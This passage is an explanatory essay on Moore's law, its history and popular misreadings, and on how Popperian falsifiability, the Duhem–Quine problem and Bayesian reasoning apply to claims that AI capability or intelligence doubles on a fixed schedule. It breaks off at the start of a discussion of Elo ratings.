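# Moore's law analogies for AI capability and the problem of unfalsifiable trend claims

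## What Moore's law says and how it was kept

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is a microscopic electronic switch, and chips compute and store data by turning these switches on and off. Gordon Moore, a chemist who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, published the first version in 1965. The industry has followed some version of it for most of the time since, and it has become the usual comparison for anything in computing that improves at a steady pace. Journalists and researchers now speak of a Moore's law for AI, in which AI ability doubles every fixed number of months. People who make such comparisons often use a version of the law that Moore never proposed.

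A trend claim is a statement that some quantity has been growing in a regular way and will continue to do so. A doubling rule, such as Moore's law, is a trend claim that specifies the quantity and a fixed time in which it doubles. "AI is improving exponentially" is a loose trend claim, not a doubling rule, because it doesn't specify what is growing.

### Exponential growth, S-curves and benchmarks

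A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, as money does at a fixed rate of compound interest. The doubling time is the time it takes to become twice as large, and it stays the same however large the quantity gets. If the quantity starts at N₀ and its doubling time is T, then after a time t it has reached

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

Doubling every two years gives five doublings in a decade, or a factor of 32, while doubling every year gives a factor of 1,024.

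On an ordinary chart, this growth looks nearly flat for a long time and then rises steeply. A logarithmic chart spaces its vertical axis so that each equal step multiplies the value by the same amount (1, 10, 100, 1,000). Taking logarithms of the formula gives log₂ N(t) = log₂ N₀ + t/T, so exponential growth appears on this chart as a straight line with slope 1/T. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Logarithmic charts also make errors look small. On an axis that runs from one to a billion, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two misses the line by a barely visible distance.

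Growth that starts out exponential often follows an S-curve, or sigmoid, slowing and then levelling off at a ceiling. The standard formula is N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), where K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. At the inflection point, the quantity has reached half its ceiling. Long before then, the formula is almost identical to a plain exponential. Even at a tenth of the ceiling, the quantity still grows at nine tenths of its early percentage rate. A plateau is a period in which a measured quantity stops growing, or grows far more slowly than the trend predicts.

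AI trend charts often plot scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to test AI systems. Unlike a transistor count, a percentage score has a built-in ceiling of 100, so its curve must eventually flatten even if the systems keep improving.

### What Moore claimed

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, argued that putting many components on one chip would become the cheap way to make electronics. A simple chip costs about the same to make however many components (transistors, resistors, diodes) it carries, so adding components at first lowers the cost of each one. But each addition also raises the chance that a flaw in the silicon will ruin the whole chip, so beyond a certain number the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cheapest number was about 50 components per chip. Moore wrote that this number had doubled roughly every year, and he saw no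 reason to expect a much different rate for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975. The doubling did not refer to a computer's speed or usefulness.

Moore drew his line through only five points, from the years 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965* page. The earliest was a single transistor, and doubling that every year for sixteen years gives 65,536, which is evidently where the forecast number came from. Moore (1995) wrote in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* that he had not expected the forecast to be very precise.

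Ten years after his first forecast, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, analysed what had produced the yearly doubling. Since 1959, larger chips had contributed a factor of about 20 and finer lines on the silicon a factor of about 32. Together they explained a 640-fold increase, but the trend required a 65,000-fold increase. Moore attributed the remaining factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. He expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep shrinking at the old pace. But he saw little room for further gains from cleverness, because a new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, left almost no surface to save. He expected only another factor of four from this source. He concluded that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

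This forecast was better than the 1965 one because Moore named the causes of the growth and identified the one that would run out. A 640-fold increase over sixteen years is 9.3 doublings, or one every 21 months, so "two years" was a cautious rounding.

Neither forecast was exactly right. The chip at the 1975 end of the original line, a CCD memory, had about 32,000 components by the count Moore used in 1995. That was half the number he had predicted, which put it a year behind at one doubling a year. The second forecast was wrong on timing. Moore had postponed the slowdown by five years because he knew which CCD memories Intel was preparing. But stray radiation from the packaging corrupted their data, the products never reached the market, and the slowdown began at once. In *Establishing Moore's Law*, Ethan Mollick (2006) judged that Moore had the slope right and the component counts too high.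 He also argued that the law looks like one accurate statement only because people replaced it each time the industry changed. Moore himself changed the quantity he tracked, from the chip with the lowest cost per component in 1965 to the most complex chips on the market in 1975.

### Eighteen months, and Tuomi's check of the data

The best-known version of Moore's law gives a doubling time of 18 months, a figure Moore disowned. In *Keynote Transcript*, a February 2003 speech to chip engineers, Moore (2003) said he had given one year and then two years, but never 18 months. The figure came from his Intel colleague David House, who reasoned that processor performance would rise faster than the number of components because the components were also getting quicker. Kanellos (2003), in *Moore's Law to rule for another decade*, reported an actual pace of about 20 months, close to House's figure.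 The trouble began when people attributed that figure to Moore and then applied it to whatever quantity they had in mind.

| Version | What doubles | Doubling time | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 forecast | Components on the chip with the lowest cost per component | 1 year | 1975 |
| 1975 forecast | Components on the most complex chips | 1 year, then about 2 years by 1980 | About 1985 |
| Popular versions | Transistors, processing power, or computing power for a fixed price | 18 months | None |

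Over forty years, a quantity that doubles every year grows about 100 million times as much as one that doubles every three years. Ilkka Tuomi, a researcher at the European Commission, made this calculation in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the most thorough attempt of its time to test the versions of the law against the data. He began with Intel's processors. The first, from 1971, had 2,250 transistors, and the Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million. Doubling every 18 months from the 1971 count gives about 1.4 billion more transistors than the Pentium 4 had, an error of some 3,400 percent. Doubling every two years gives only about 10 million too many.

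Tuomi then plotted nearly every processor Intel had sold and found that the pace was irregular. Transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, about every 33 months after the 80386 processor of the 1980s, and about every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. Around 2000 they jumped, largely because Intel had begun to put memory, which packs transistors more tightly, on the same piece of silicon as the processor. One version of the Celeron chip had 7.5 million transistors, and its successor a few months later had 19 million because of the added memory.

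Tuomi found even less support for the popular law in processing speed. Instructions per second on Intel chips doubled in somewhat more than three years, and did not rise for about three and a half years after 1982. There was also no stable way to measure speed. An industry group published a standard set of test programs in 1989, but computer makers soon learned to tune their software to those programs, so some of the tests mainly measured skill at tuning, a weakness that AI benchmarks share. The group had to revise the set in 1992, 1995 and 2001.

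Tuomi reported that desktop computer prices, adjusted for quality, fell 18 percent a year from 1976 to 1989 and 41 percent a year from 1994 to 1999, and converted these rates into halving times of about 50 and 24 months. The correct halving times are about 42 and 16 months. Prices therefore halved much more slowly than under the popular 18-month rule in the first period, and slightly faster in the second.

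Tuomi's conclusion that Moore's law had never been valid goes too far. Moore's 1975 forecast concerned the most complex chips, and cheap and portable models pull down a trend fitted to everything a company sells. Tuomi's own endpoints, the first Intel processor and the Pentium 4, give an average doubling time of 24.5 months. Tuomi's argument about dates is stronger. The 16-kilobit memory chip dates from 1976 if one goes by when it became available, and perhaps from 1983 if one goes by when it sold in the largest numbers. Under the two-year rule, that seven-year difference amounts to three and a half doublings, enough to make almost any trend line fit or fail.

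Choosing the starting point has a similar effect. In Microprocessor Report (2004), Tom Halfhill started from 50 transistors in 1965 and calculated that a chip in 2004 would have 27.4 trillion if the count doubled every 12 months, 3.3 billion if it doubled every 18, and 37 million if it doubled every 24. Intel's processors that year had between 125 million and 592 million. Halfhill thought the two-year version was about right, though its figure was low by a factor of at least three. But Moore never proposed a two-year doubling for the years before 1975. Applying it from 1975, when his count was 32,000 components, gives about 740 million for 2004, close to Intel's largest chip.

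### What broke and what survived

Adding transistors would have improved chips much less without a second regularity, which Robert Dennard of IBM described in 1974. If engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions by 30 percent and lower its voltage by the same proportion, it takes up about half the area and uses about half the power while switching about 40 percent faster. Power per square millimeter stays the same, so each generation of chips could run faster without running hotter. House's prediction that performance would double every 18 months depended on these speed gains.

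Dennard scaling ended around 2005. Voltages could not keep falling, and very small transistors leak current even when they are switched off. Moore had pointed to both problems in his 2003 speech, guessing that the minimum would be about one volt. Intel retreated from ever higher clock speeds, and manufacturers began putting several processors on one chip. Halfhill noted at the time that some people mistook this retreat for the end of Moore's law. They were confusing clock speed with transistor count, which kept rising.

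Gains in energy efficiency slowed as well. In 2010 Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, reported that the number of computations a machine can perform per joule had doubled about every 1.57 years since the 1950s, a trend now called Koomey's law. The trend explained more than 98 percent of the variation in the data. Koomey and Samuel Naffziger reanalyzed the data in 2016 and found that the doubling time since 2000 had been about 2.6 years. Over a decade, the earlier rate produces a gain of about 80-fold and the later rate a gain of about 14-fold. The slowdown was already ten years old when Koomey published the law, but it was not apparent from the 2010 analysis despite the close fit.

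Transistor counts have held up better, although how well now depends on what counts as a chip. Nvidia's Blackwell AI processor, presented in 2024 and shipped in volume in 2025, has 208 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon joined in one package. Apple's M3 Ultra of 2025, also a joined pair, has 184 billion. Nvidia's Rubin, presented in January 2026, has 336 billion. Doubling every two years from Intel's 2,250 transistors in 1971 gives about 213 billion in 2024, 302 billion in 2025 and 427 billion in 2026. Counting the whole package and dating it by its announcement puts Blackwell almost exactly on this trend and Rubin about eight months behind. Counting a single piece of silicon gives Blackwell 104 billion transistors and puts it two years behind. Intel has also moved to the larger unit, and its stated aim, on its public page *Moore's Law*, is a trillion transistors "on a package".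 In 2022 the head of Nvidia declared the law dead and the head of Intel declared it alive, and both could find figures to support them because the unit is so loosely defined.

### The forecast as a target

The curve stayed steady partly because people worked to keep it steady. Moore told W. Wayt Gibbs, in *Gordon E. Moore* (1997), an interview for Scientific American, that the law had become in one respect "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive, so they spent what it took. Moore estimated that the industry was then putting 20 to 30 billion dollars a year into research and development. Trade bodies drew up roadmaps that detailed what chips and manufacturing tools would have to achieve and by when, and each company tried to get ahead of them. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of the law at Fairchild and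 Intel, Moore and his closest associates promoted the law and created the national and international roadmaps to set the pace for Intel's suppliers.

The target's influence on the industry is disputed. Tuomi rejected the idea that Moore's law was self-fulfilling and credited outside demand, since calculators, personal computers and later the internet each created a market when chip makers badly needed one. If that is right, the steady growth depended a good deal on luck. Tuomi also found that the international roadmap of 2001 defined Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months but based its near-term processor forecasts on a doubling every three years, so the planners had relaxed the target while still calling it Moore's law.

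Either way, a managed curve is hard to use as evidence. If the transistor count falls behind the line, physical limits may have prevented the next doubling, the money may have run out, or companies may have decided that the doubling was not worth buying. The miss contradicts only the combined claim that companies could double the count and would pay to do so. Staying on the line is also hard to interpret, because each doubling may cost far more than the one before. In 1995 Moore noted that a typical piece of manufacturing equipment had cost about $12,000 in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million. He also extrapolated the industry's sales, which on their existing trend would have reached a tenth of world output by about 2025 and all of it by the middle of the century. Sales growth had to slow, and he expected money to limit progress at least as much as physics would. A doubling rule for something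 people pay to double should therefore be reported with the cost of each doubling.

Moore's original forecast was still open to test, for three reasons:

- It named a countable quantity, components on a chip. The condition that the chip be the cheapest per component was harder to check, because it requires manufacturers' cost figures, and Moore had dropped it by 1975.
- It gave a rate, a doubling every year, so that anyone could work out how many components there should be in a given year.
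- It gave an end date, 1975, along with the number that should be true by then.

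## When a claim about a trend can be proved wrong

Moore's 1965 forecast was testable because it gave a quantity, a rate and an end date. Many claims about technological progress leave out at least one of these, and it is not always obvious whether they could still be proved wrong. Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, gave the best-known account of how to tell. In *Science*, a lecture on his own work, Popper (1962) recalled that he had been asking since 1919 when a theory should count as scientific. His answer was that it must be falsifiable, meaning that someone could describe in advance an observation that would contradict it.

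### What falsifiability requires

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) illustrated falsifiability with the weather. "It will rain here tomorrow" is falsifiable because a dry day would contradict it, while "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is unfalsifiable because it fits any weather. A falsifiable claim can still be true and survive every test.

The criterion rests on a difference between universal and existential statements. A universal statement, such as "all ravens are black", covers an unlimited number of cases, so no number of black ravens can prove it, but a single white one refutes it. An existential statement with no limit on place or time, such as "there are white ravens", can be proved by one white raven, but no search can refute it because some place or time always remains unsearched. A search can refute an existential statement limited to a particular place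 and time, such as "there is a white raven in this aviary today".

Popper used an example from chemistry to show how an existential claim can be made testable. The periodic table implied that an element with atomic number 72 existed, but attempts to find it failed until the physicist Niels Bohr predicted several of its properties from his theory of the atom. Chemists then knew what to look for and found the element, now called hafnium.

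Popper thought that unfalsifiable ideas could be meaningful and that some of them, such as early speculation about atoms, had helped science. He also held that a claim conveys more information the more it rules out. A forecast that a quantity will lie between 1,000 and 1,100 in 2030 rules out more than a forecast that it will exceed 1,000, so it is more likely to be wrong but more informative if it is right.

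### Trends and laws

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957, Popper attacked the belief that history follows laws that fix its future course. His main targets were political, but he counted technical progress among the trends that people mistake for laws, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper*.

A law holds whenever its conditions hold. Popper's example, reprinted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, is a thread that breaks under any weight above one pound. If someone hangs two pounds on it, we can predict that it will break. This prediction combines the law with a statement of the conditions. Because the law covers every thread of the same kind, anyone can test it again on another one.

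A trend is a fact about one stretch of history. Moore's data up to 1964 would still show a yearly doubling even if the number of components had never risen again. To extend the trend to 1966, a forecaster needs a reason to think that whatever produced the doubling will continue. Popper's example was Marx's claim that factories and machinery tend to accumulate. He pointed out that nobody should expect this to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. He advised anyone studying a trend to keep trying to imagine conditions under which it would disappear, and called the failure to do so "a poverty of imagination".

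The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes Popper to mean that no prediction, conditional or unconditional, can rest on a trend. But in the passage itself, Popper accepted that people can explain some trends, and that an explained trend lasts as long as its conditions do. This leaves room for a prediction of the form "if these conditions continue, so will the trend".

Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally because the solar system is isolated from outside disturbance and repeats its motions. Industries are neither isolated nor repetitive. The development of chips has also happened only once, which makes it hard to learn from the record alone when a change is coming. In another passage that Farnam Street reprints, Popper observed that even the most careful study of one caterpillar will not help anyone predict that it will become a butterfly.

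In the preface to *A Miséria do Historicismo*, the Portuguese translation of *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper (1980) also argued that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history, at least insofar as new knowledge affects it, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. This argument is weaker against forecasts of how fast technology will advance than against forecasts of what people will discover. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn next year without knowing which ones, and Moore could estimate how many components a chip would carry without knowing every design that would make it possible. But the insurer can learn from thousands of similar houses, while Moore had only one industry, and the failure of a single product was enough to upset his 1975 forecast. Popper allowed that social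 scientists can test theories by predicting that certain developments will occur under certain conditions.

### Wright's law and the value of naming a condition

Wright's law is a trend claim that has its condition built in. It takes its name from Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer who published it in 1936, and it holds that the cost of making something falls by a fixed share each time cumulative production doubles. Cumulative production is the total number of units ever made. In symbols,

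C = C₁ × x^(−w)

where x is cumulative production, C₁ is the cost of the first unit and w measures how quickly the cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so a value of 0.32 for w means a fall of about 20 percent per doubling. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) gives the usual reasoning behind such curves. Cumulative production stands for experience, and firms with more experience make improvements that cut costs. The same paper cites Ford's Model T as a product whose cost followed the law quite well for a time.

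Under a rule like Moore's law, the cost falls by a fixed share every year, whatever happens to production. The two rules agree when cumulative production grows exponentially. If it doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, the cost falls 20 percent every two years under either rule. Their predictions differ when production growth speeds up or slows down.

Suppose an industry has made 100,000 units in total, the total has been doubling every two years, and each doubling has cut the unit cost by 20 percent. If this continues for ten years, the total reaches 3.2 million and the cost falls to about 33 percent of its present level. If yearly output instead freezes at its present level of about 35,000 units, the total after ten years is only about 447,000, a little more than two doublings, and the cost under Wright's law is about 62 percent of its present level. The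 rule based on the calendar gives 33 percent in both cases. Someone using Wright's law would know to watch output and could estimate roughly how much a freeze would matter.

In practice the extra condition is harder to test than this example suggests. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017), cumulative production tends to grow along a fairly smooth exponential, because adding up many years of output evens out the good and bad ones. This makes it hard to distinguish from a steady trend in time, so the two rules make similar forecasts. Wright's law can forecast noticeably better only where the growth of cumulative production fluctuates a great deal. An industry that has never had a long slump therefore provides little evidence that production, rather than something else that grew alongside it, brought costs down. Lower costs may also increase production,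 since cheaper products sell more.

*AI 'time horizons' are mostly not about time*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same approach to AI. It concerns a measure devised by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the system completes with a given probability, usually 50 percent. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially over time. The essay proposes that the real driver is the amount of relevant training data, and that the time horizon rises as a power of that amount. If so, the trend should flatten when developers can no longer increase data so quickly. The author guesses that the computing power used to generate practice data has been growing about tenfold a year and could soon slow to about fourfold. If relevant data grew in step with that computing power, the proposed rule would make the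 time horizon's doubling time about two thirds longer.

A claim that ties changes in the time horizon to changes in relevant data is more useful than "the line goes up", because it names a condition under which the trend should change. But the author admits that measuring data is among the harder things to do, especially deciding which data are relevant to a task. Until someone settles on a measure, a defender of the claim could attribute any change in the time horizon to a change in relevant data. Naming a condition makes a claim easier to test only if people can observe that condition separately from the trend.

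### Three sentences about a curve

Three sentences cover much of what people say about exponential trends:

- "X doubles every T months until date D on instrument M."
- "Growth will resume."
- "All exponentials end."

The claim that X, as measured by instrument M, will double every T until date D can be proved wrong because it specifies a measuring procedure and an end date. X is some quantity, and an instrument is a fixed procedure for measuring it, such as a count of components or a benchmark. Suppose that X is 100 on 1 January 2027, T is six months and D is 1 January 2029. The claim then implies readings of 400 on 1 January 2028 and 1,600 on 1 January 2029. If readings are exact, a reading of 700 on the later date would prove it false, and so would any reading other than 400 on the earlier one.

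People tend to say "growth will resume" during a plateau. This is an existential statement about the future, claiming that X will grow again at some later date. A single spell of growth would prove it right, but even a century without growth would not contradict it, because growth could still begin the day after the latest reading.

The opposing claim that "all exponentials end" has the same defect. Ten more years of doubling would not contradict it, because it doesn't say when growth will stop. It is very probably true, since the world has limited material, energy and money. But it does little to help anyone decide whether to expect another doubling, because it was as true in 1965, when chips had decades of growth ahead, as it would have been just before a collapse.

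Neither undated sentence rules out any finite record, so the two are also compatible with each other. If a curve stalled, resumed and finally stopped, both speakers would have been right. An optimist and a sceptic who exchange these sentences may feel that they disagree, but no chart could settle the matter.

Popper identified the source of this problem in a note on coin tosses. "After every heads there will at some point be a tails" is unfalsifiable, because a tails could still follow any run of heads, however long. "After every heads the very next toss will be tails" is falsifiable, because two heads in a row would disprove it. The claims differ only in that the second limits when the tails must come.

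Adding a deadline therefore makes it possible to prove both undated claims wrong. They also need a minimum amount of growth, because otherwise a rise from 100 to 101 would count as resumed growth.

| Original sentence | With a deadline | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| "Growth will resume" | X has stalled at 100 and will reach 200 on M by 1 January 2029 | No reading reaches 200 by that date |
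| "All exponentials end" | X has been doubling every six months from 100, and will be below 800 on M on 1 January 2029 instead of 1,600 | A reading of 800 or more on that date |

A claim with a deadline far in the future can be falsifiable without being much use. Nobody now alive is likely to see "Growth will resume by 2200" fail. An optimist and a sceptic can do better by agreeing on a nearer date and a threshold, with the optimist predicting a reading above it and the sceptic a reading below. Any clear reading will then prove one of them wrong. The loser can make a new claim with a later date, but the old one has still failed.

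### Noisy readings

A claim about a trend usually means that readings will scatter around a line, with small deviations common and large ones rare. Because this is a claim about probabilities, no reading can strictly contradict it. Popper raised this problem against his own theory. A thousand heads in a row would be extremely improbable for a fair coin but not impossible, so it would not contradict the claim that the coin is fair. A defender of that claim can always say that the thousand tosses are an unusual stretch in a much longer, ordinary series.

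Popper thought that allowing this defence would let chance explain anything. Even gravity could be an accident, if particles moved at random and happened for a while to move as the law requires. He proposed a rule that researchers should treat extremely improbable results as ruled out, and should never explain an effect they can reproduce at will as a series of coincidences. Logic does not require this rule, so researchers have to decide to adopt it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar element of decision in his account of observation, where he compared accepting a test result to a jury's verdict, which jurors reach by agreed procedures and a later court may overturn.

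Popper answered the objection that the dividing line is arbitrary by arguing that its exact position hardly matters when the number of observations is very large. If someone tosses a fair coin a million times, the share of heads has about a one in a thousand chance of differing from 50 percent by more than 0.16 percentage points, and about a one in a million chance of differing by more than 0.24 points. So making the standard a thousand times stricter moves the boundary by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

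With only 100 tosses, the same two boundaries lie about 16 and 24 points from 50 percent, so 30 heads would lead to rejection under one standard and acceptance under the other. Trend claims are usually closer to this case. With as few readings as Moore had in 1965, the choice of standard can determine whether a claim is rejected, so anyone making a trend claim should choose the standard before the readings come in.

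Popper also required that a deviation be reproducible before it counts as a refutation. Nobody can repeat the year 2028, but people can repeat a measurement to check for error and see whether later readings stay on the same side of the trend line. Several low readings in a row are far stronger evidence against a trend than one.

The dated doubling rule can therefore fail only once someone has said how large a miss counts, and the same is true of the two repaired sentences. Allowing for noise does not make the undated sentences testable. They do not make any measurement improbable, so a rule that rejects claims when the results are improbable could never reject them.

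### Which assumption failed?

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. To derive a prediction from a hypothesis, a scientist also needs many other assumptions, for example about how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic alone doesn't determine which. The American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine later went further, arguing that people can keep any statement whatever happens if they are willing to change enough of their other beliefs. Philosophers call this difficulty the Duhem–Quine problem.

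In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Two astronomers kept the theory and dropped the assumption that there was no other large planet nearby. They calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune there. Had Galle seen nothing, he could have blamed the atmosphere or his telescope. The philosopher Imre Lakatos made this point in arguing that scientists protect their central theories with a belt of auxiliary hypotheses.

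Popper accepted that a failed prediction refutes the whole system used to derive it, and that researchers at first have to guess which part to change. He also admitted that a defender can always escape refutation by inventing an assumption or altering a definition. He tried to exclude such escapes by a rule of method, and he asked scientists to state their systems precisely enough that everyone would recognise any new assumption as a revision.

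A dated doubling rule is easier to prove wrong if it names the test. "AI ability doubles every six months until 2029" depends on the assumption that some test measures ability properly, so a defender can blame the test after a disappointing result. "The score on test M doubles every six months until 2029" does not depend on that assumption, and a defender can only argue that the testers made a mistake or changed the test. However, the narrower claim is less informative about what people actually care about. Someone can still make the broader claim if they state the link between test and ability as a separate assumption that can fail separately.

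Because of the Duhem–Quine problem, a missed doubling shows only that either the trend claim or one of the assumptions used with it is wrong. The fewer the assumptions, the more the miss counts against the trend. The same applies to the repaired sentences. "Growth will resume" and "All exponentials end" gain no protection from the problem, because they never yield a failed prediction to explain away. A defender who keeps finding new assumptions to blame for missed dates in effect turns a dated claim into an undated one, as safe from refutation as "Growth will resume".

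### Evidence in degrees

Bayesians treat belief as a matter of probability, so evidence can make a claim more or less likely without refuting it. When a result comes in, they multiply the odds between two claims by the ratio of the result's probabilities under each, which shifts the odds toward the claim that made the result more probable.

Suppose the reading of X at the start of 2029 could fall in any of ten ranges. A sharp claim gives 90 percent probability to the range around 1,600 and divides the remaining 10 percent evenly among the other nine. A vague claim gives 10 percent to each range. If the reading falls in the range around 1,600, the odds move by a factor of nine in favour of the sharp claim. If it falls anywhere else, they move by a factor of nine in favour of the vague one. No result favours the vague claim over the guess of someone who has no idea, since that person would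 also give each range 10 percent. On the Bayesian view, a vague claim earns little credit when it fits the result because it would fit almost anything.

On this account, the undated claims look worse than merely unfalsifiable. "All exponentials end" is nearly certain from the start, so no record can make it much more probable. Popper and the Bayesians disagree about whether scientists should want such claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper held that a theory with more content is less probable, and that science should prefer such theories as long as they survive severe tests. A Bayesian would accept the nearly certain claim, but would have no reason to think that the person making it is a good forecaster.

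Under the Bayesian approach, unlike Popper's definition, a plateau can count by degrees against "Growth will resume," provided that the speaker has some view about timing. Suppose an optimist is 90 percent sure that growth will resume and thinks that, if it does, it is equally likely to do so in any of the next ten years. Bayes's rule reduces the 90 percent to about 82 percent after five years without growth, about 47 percent after nine, and zero after ten. The decline would be slower if the optimist spread the probability over a longer period.

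A similar calculation applies to the sceptic. Someone certain that exponential growth will end, and who thinks the end equally likely in any of the next ten years, expects it after five years on average. If growth continues for four years, the sceptic is still just as certain that it will end, but the expected date moves to seven years from the start. The dated doubling rule changes least. A single miss makes it less probable without refuting it. The size of the drop depends on how probable such a reading was under the rule and under rival claims.

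## Whether intelligence is a quantity that can double

The most ambitious version of the Moore's law analogy holds that intelligence itself doubles. On 26 February 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted that a new Moore's law might start soon, with the amount of intelligence in the universe doubling every 18 months. According to LDCloud's *The father of ChatGPT proposed a new Moore's Law* (2023), an AI scientist at Meta called the statement too vague, the software engineer Grady Booch asked what Altman was talking about, and the AI critic Gary Marcus replied that it was the hype about AI that doubled every 18 months.

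Altman gave a doubling time, the same 18 months that people wrongly attribute to Moore, but no way to measure intelligence and no end date. Since he said only that the doubling might start soon, a year without doubling would not have contradicted him.

It is also unclear what to count. "The amount of intelligence in the universe" suggests a total over all minds, which requires an amount for each mind. If every copy of one AI model counts the same, running twice as many copies doubles the machines' contribution, and the rule becomes a claim about how many copies are running. But adding those copies to people, or to copies of a better model, requires a way to compare how much intelligence each has. LDCloud suggested computing power, academic papers, patents and data storage as possible measures. All of these can double, but the rule would then describe the chosen measure rather than intelligence.

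Altman made another claim about totals at a summit in India in February 2026, suggesting that data centres could hold more intellectual capacity than human minds by the end of 2028 (Forbes India, *Data centres to hold more intellectual capacity than humans by 2028*). This version has a deadline, but still no unit for comparing the two totals.

In his 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that the intelligence of an AI model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, as PC Gamer reported. If so, each doubling of resources adds the same amount of intelligence, and intelligence rises in a straight line when resources double at a steady rate. This doesn't strictly conflict with the 2023 remark, which was about the total intelligence of all minds, not one model. But because it gives a formula for intelligence, we can ask what "twice as intelligent" would mean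 under it.

If a developer uses 1,000 units of resources, the base-ten logarithm is 3, and doubling it to 6 takes a million units, a thousandfold increase. If the same resources are measured in units a tenth of the size, the developer uses 10,000 of them, the logarithm is 4, and doubling it to 8 takes 100 million, a ten-thousandfold increase. The increase in resources needed to double intelligence therefore depends on the choice of unit, so the formula gives "twice as intelligent" no fixed meaning.

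### What "doubles" requires

The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens introduced the usual names for kinds of scale in 1946. Temperature can illustrate the three that matter here.

An ordinal scale gives only order. Someone who sorts five baths by touch and numbers them 1 to 5 from coolest to hottest knows that bath 4 is hotter than bath 2, but not by how much. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, cites the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which one scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

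On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. Warming water from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius raises its temperature as much as warming it from 20 to 30. But water at 20 degrees is not twice as hot as water at 10, because the ratio depends on the scale. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 50.

A ratio scale has a true zero, so multiples are meaningful. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature. Water at 20°C is at about 293 kelvins and water at 10°C is at about 283, so the warmer water is about 3.5 percent hotter.

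| Scale | Changes to the numbers that lose no information | What one can claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | "Hotter than" | Baths ranked by touch |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number and adding any number | "The second rise was twice as large" | Celsius |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | "Twice as hot" | Kelvin |

A claim that a quantity doubles needs a ratio scale. An interval scale supports the weaker claim that the gains double. Temperatures of 10, 20, 40 and 80 degrees Celsius are 50, 68, 104 and 176 degrees Fahrenheit. The Fahrenheit readings don't double, but the rises between them do, from 18 to 36 to 72.

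An ordinal scale doesn't support comparisons of differences or ratios. Suppose the best AI system scores 10, 20, 30 and 40 on some test in four successive years. The table applies two formulas to those scores.

| Year | Score s | 2^(s/10) | log₂(s/10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 30 | 8 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 40 | 16 | 2 |

All three columns put the systems in the same order, but the scores in the first rise steadily, the numbers in the second double every year, and those in the third rise more and more slowly. If the test gives only order, the three descriptions are equally good, and an optimist and a sceptic can each pick the one they like. The doubling time is also a matter of choice, since 2^(s/20) doubles every two years and 2^(s/5) every six months.

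Anyone who chooses the formula after seeing the scores can make any rising series double every year, and only a year without a rise could refute the resulting claim. Suppose a score s is 10, 20, 30 and 40 in four successive years. The formula 2^(s/10) turns these scores into 2, 4, 8 and 16. If the formula is fixed before the fifth reading, continued doubling predicts a score of 50. A score of 45 would refute that prediction, because it gives about 23 instead of 32. Fixing the formula makes the claim testable, but it provides no reason to call the transformed number intelligence.

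### Measures that have real multiples

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026), which Gregory Lewis wrote as a contractor for the research organisation Forethought, argues that no existing measure of AI provides even an interval scale of capability. Lewis reasons that a measurement has to track the thing it measures, and that thing has to track what people care about. Loose relationships are enough to preserve order, so a student who beats another on a maths test is probably better at maths. But for differences and multiples in the measurement to match those in what people care about, both relationships must be almost as strict as a law of nature.

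Some abilities can be measured in multiples. Someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. Footballing ability has no equivalent measure. Running speed helps a footballer, but nobody thinks that footballing ability rises in proportion to it.

Doubling a percentage score on a benchmark, say from 10 to 20 percent, does not show that ability has doubled, because a system that scores zero may still have some of the relevant ability. A system that scores 100 may still have a great deal to learn, and no score above 50 percent can double. The value of a percentage point also depends on the task. An autopilot that gives correct commands 90 percent of the time is useless, and nearly all the value lies in the last fraction of a percent, whereas a system that made a scientific breakthrough in one attempt out of a hundred would already be extraordinary.

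Games offer a better case. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a rating system for chess in which the probability that player A beats player B depends only on the difference between their ratings, S_A and S_B:

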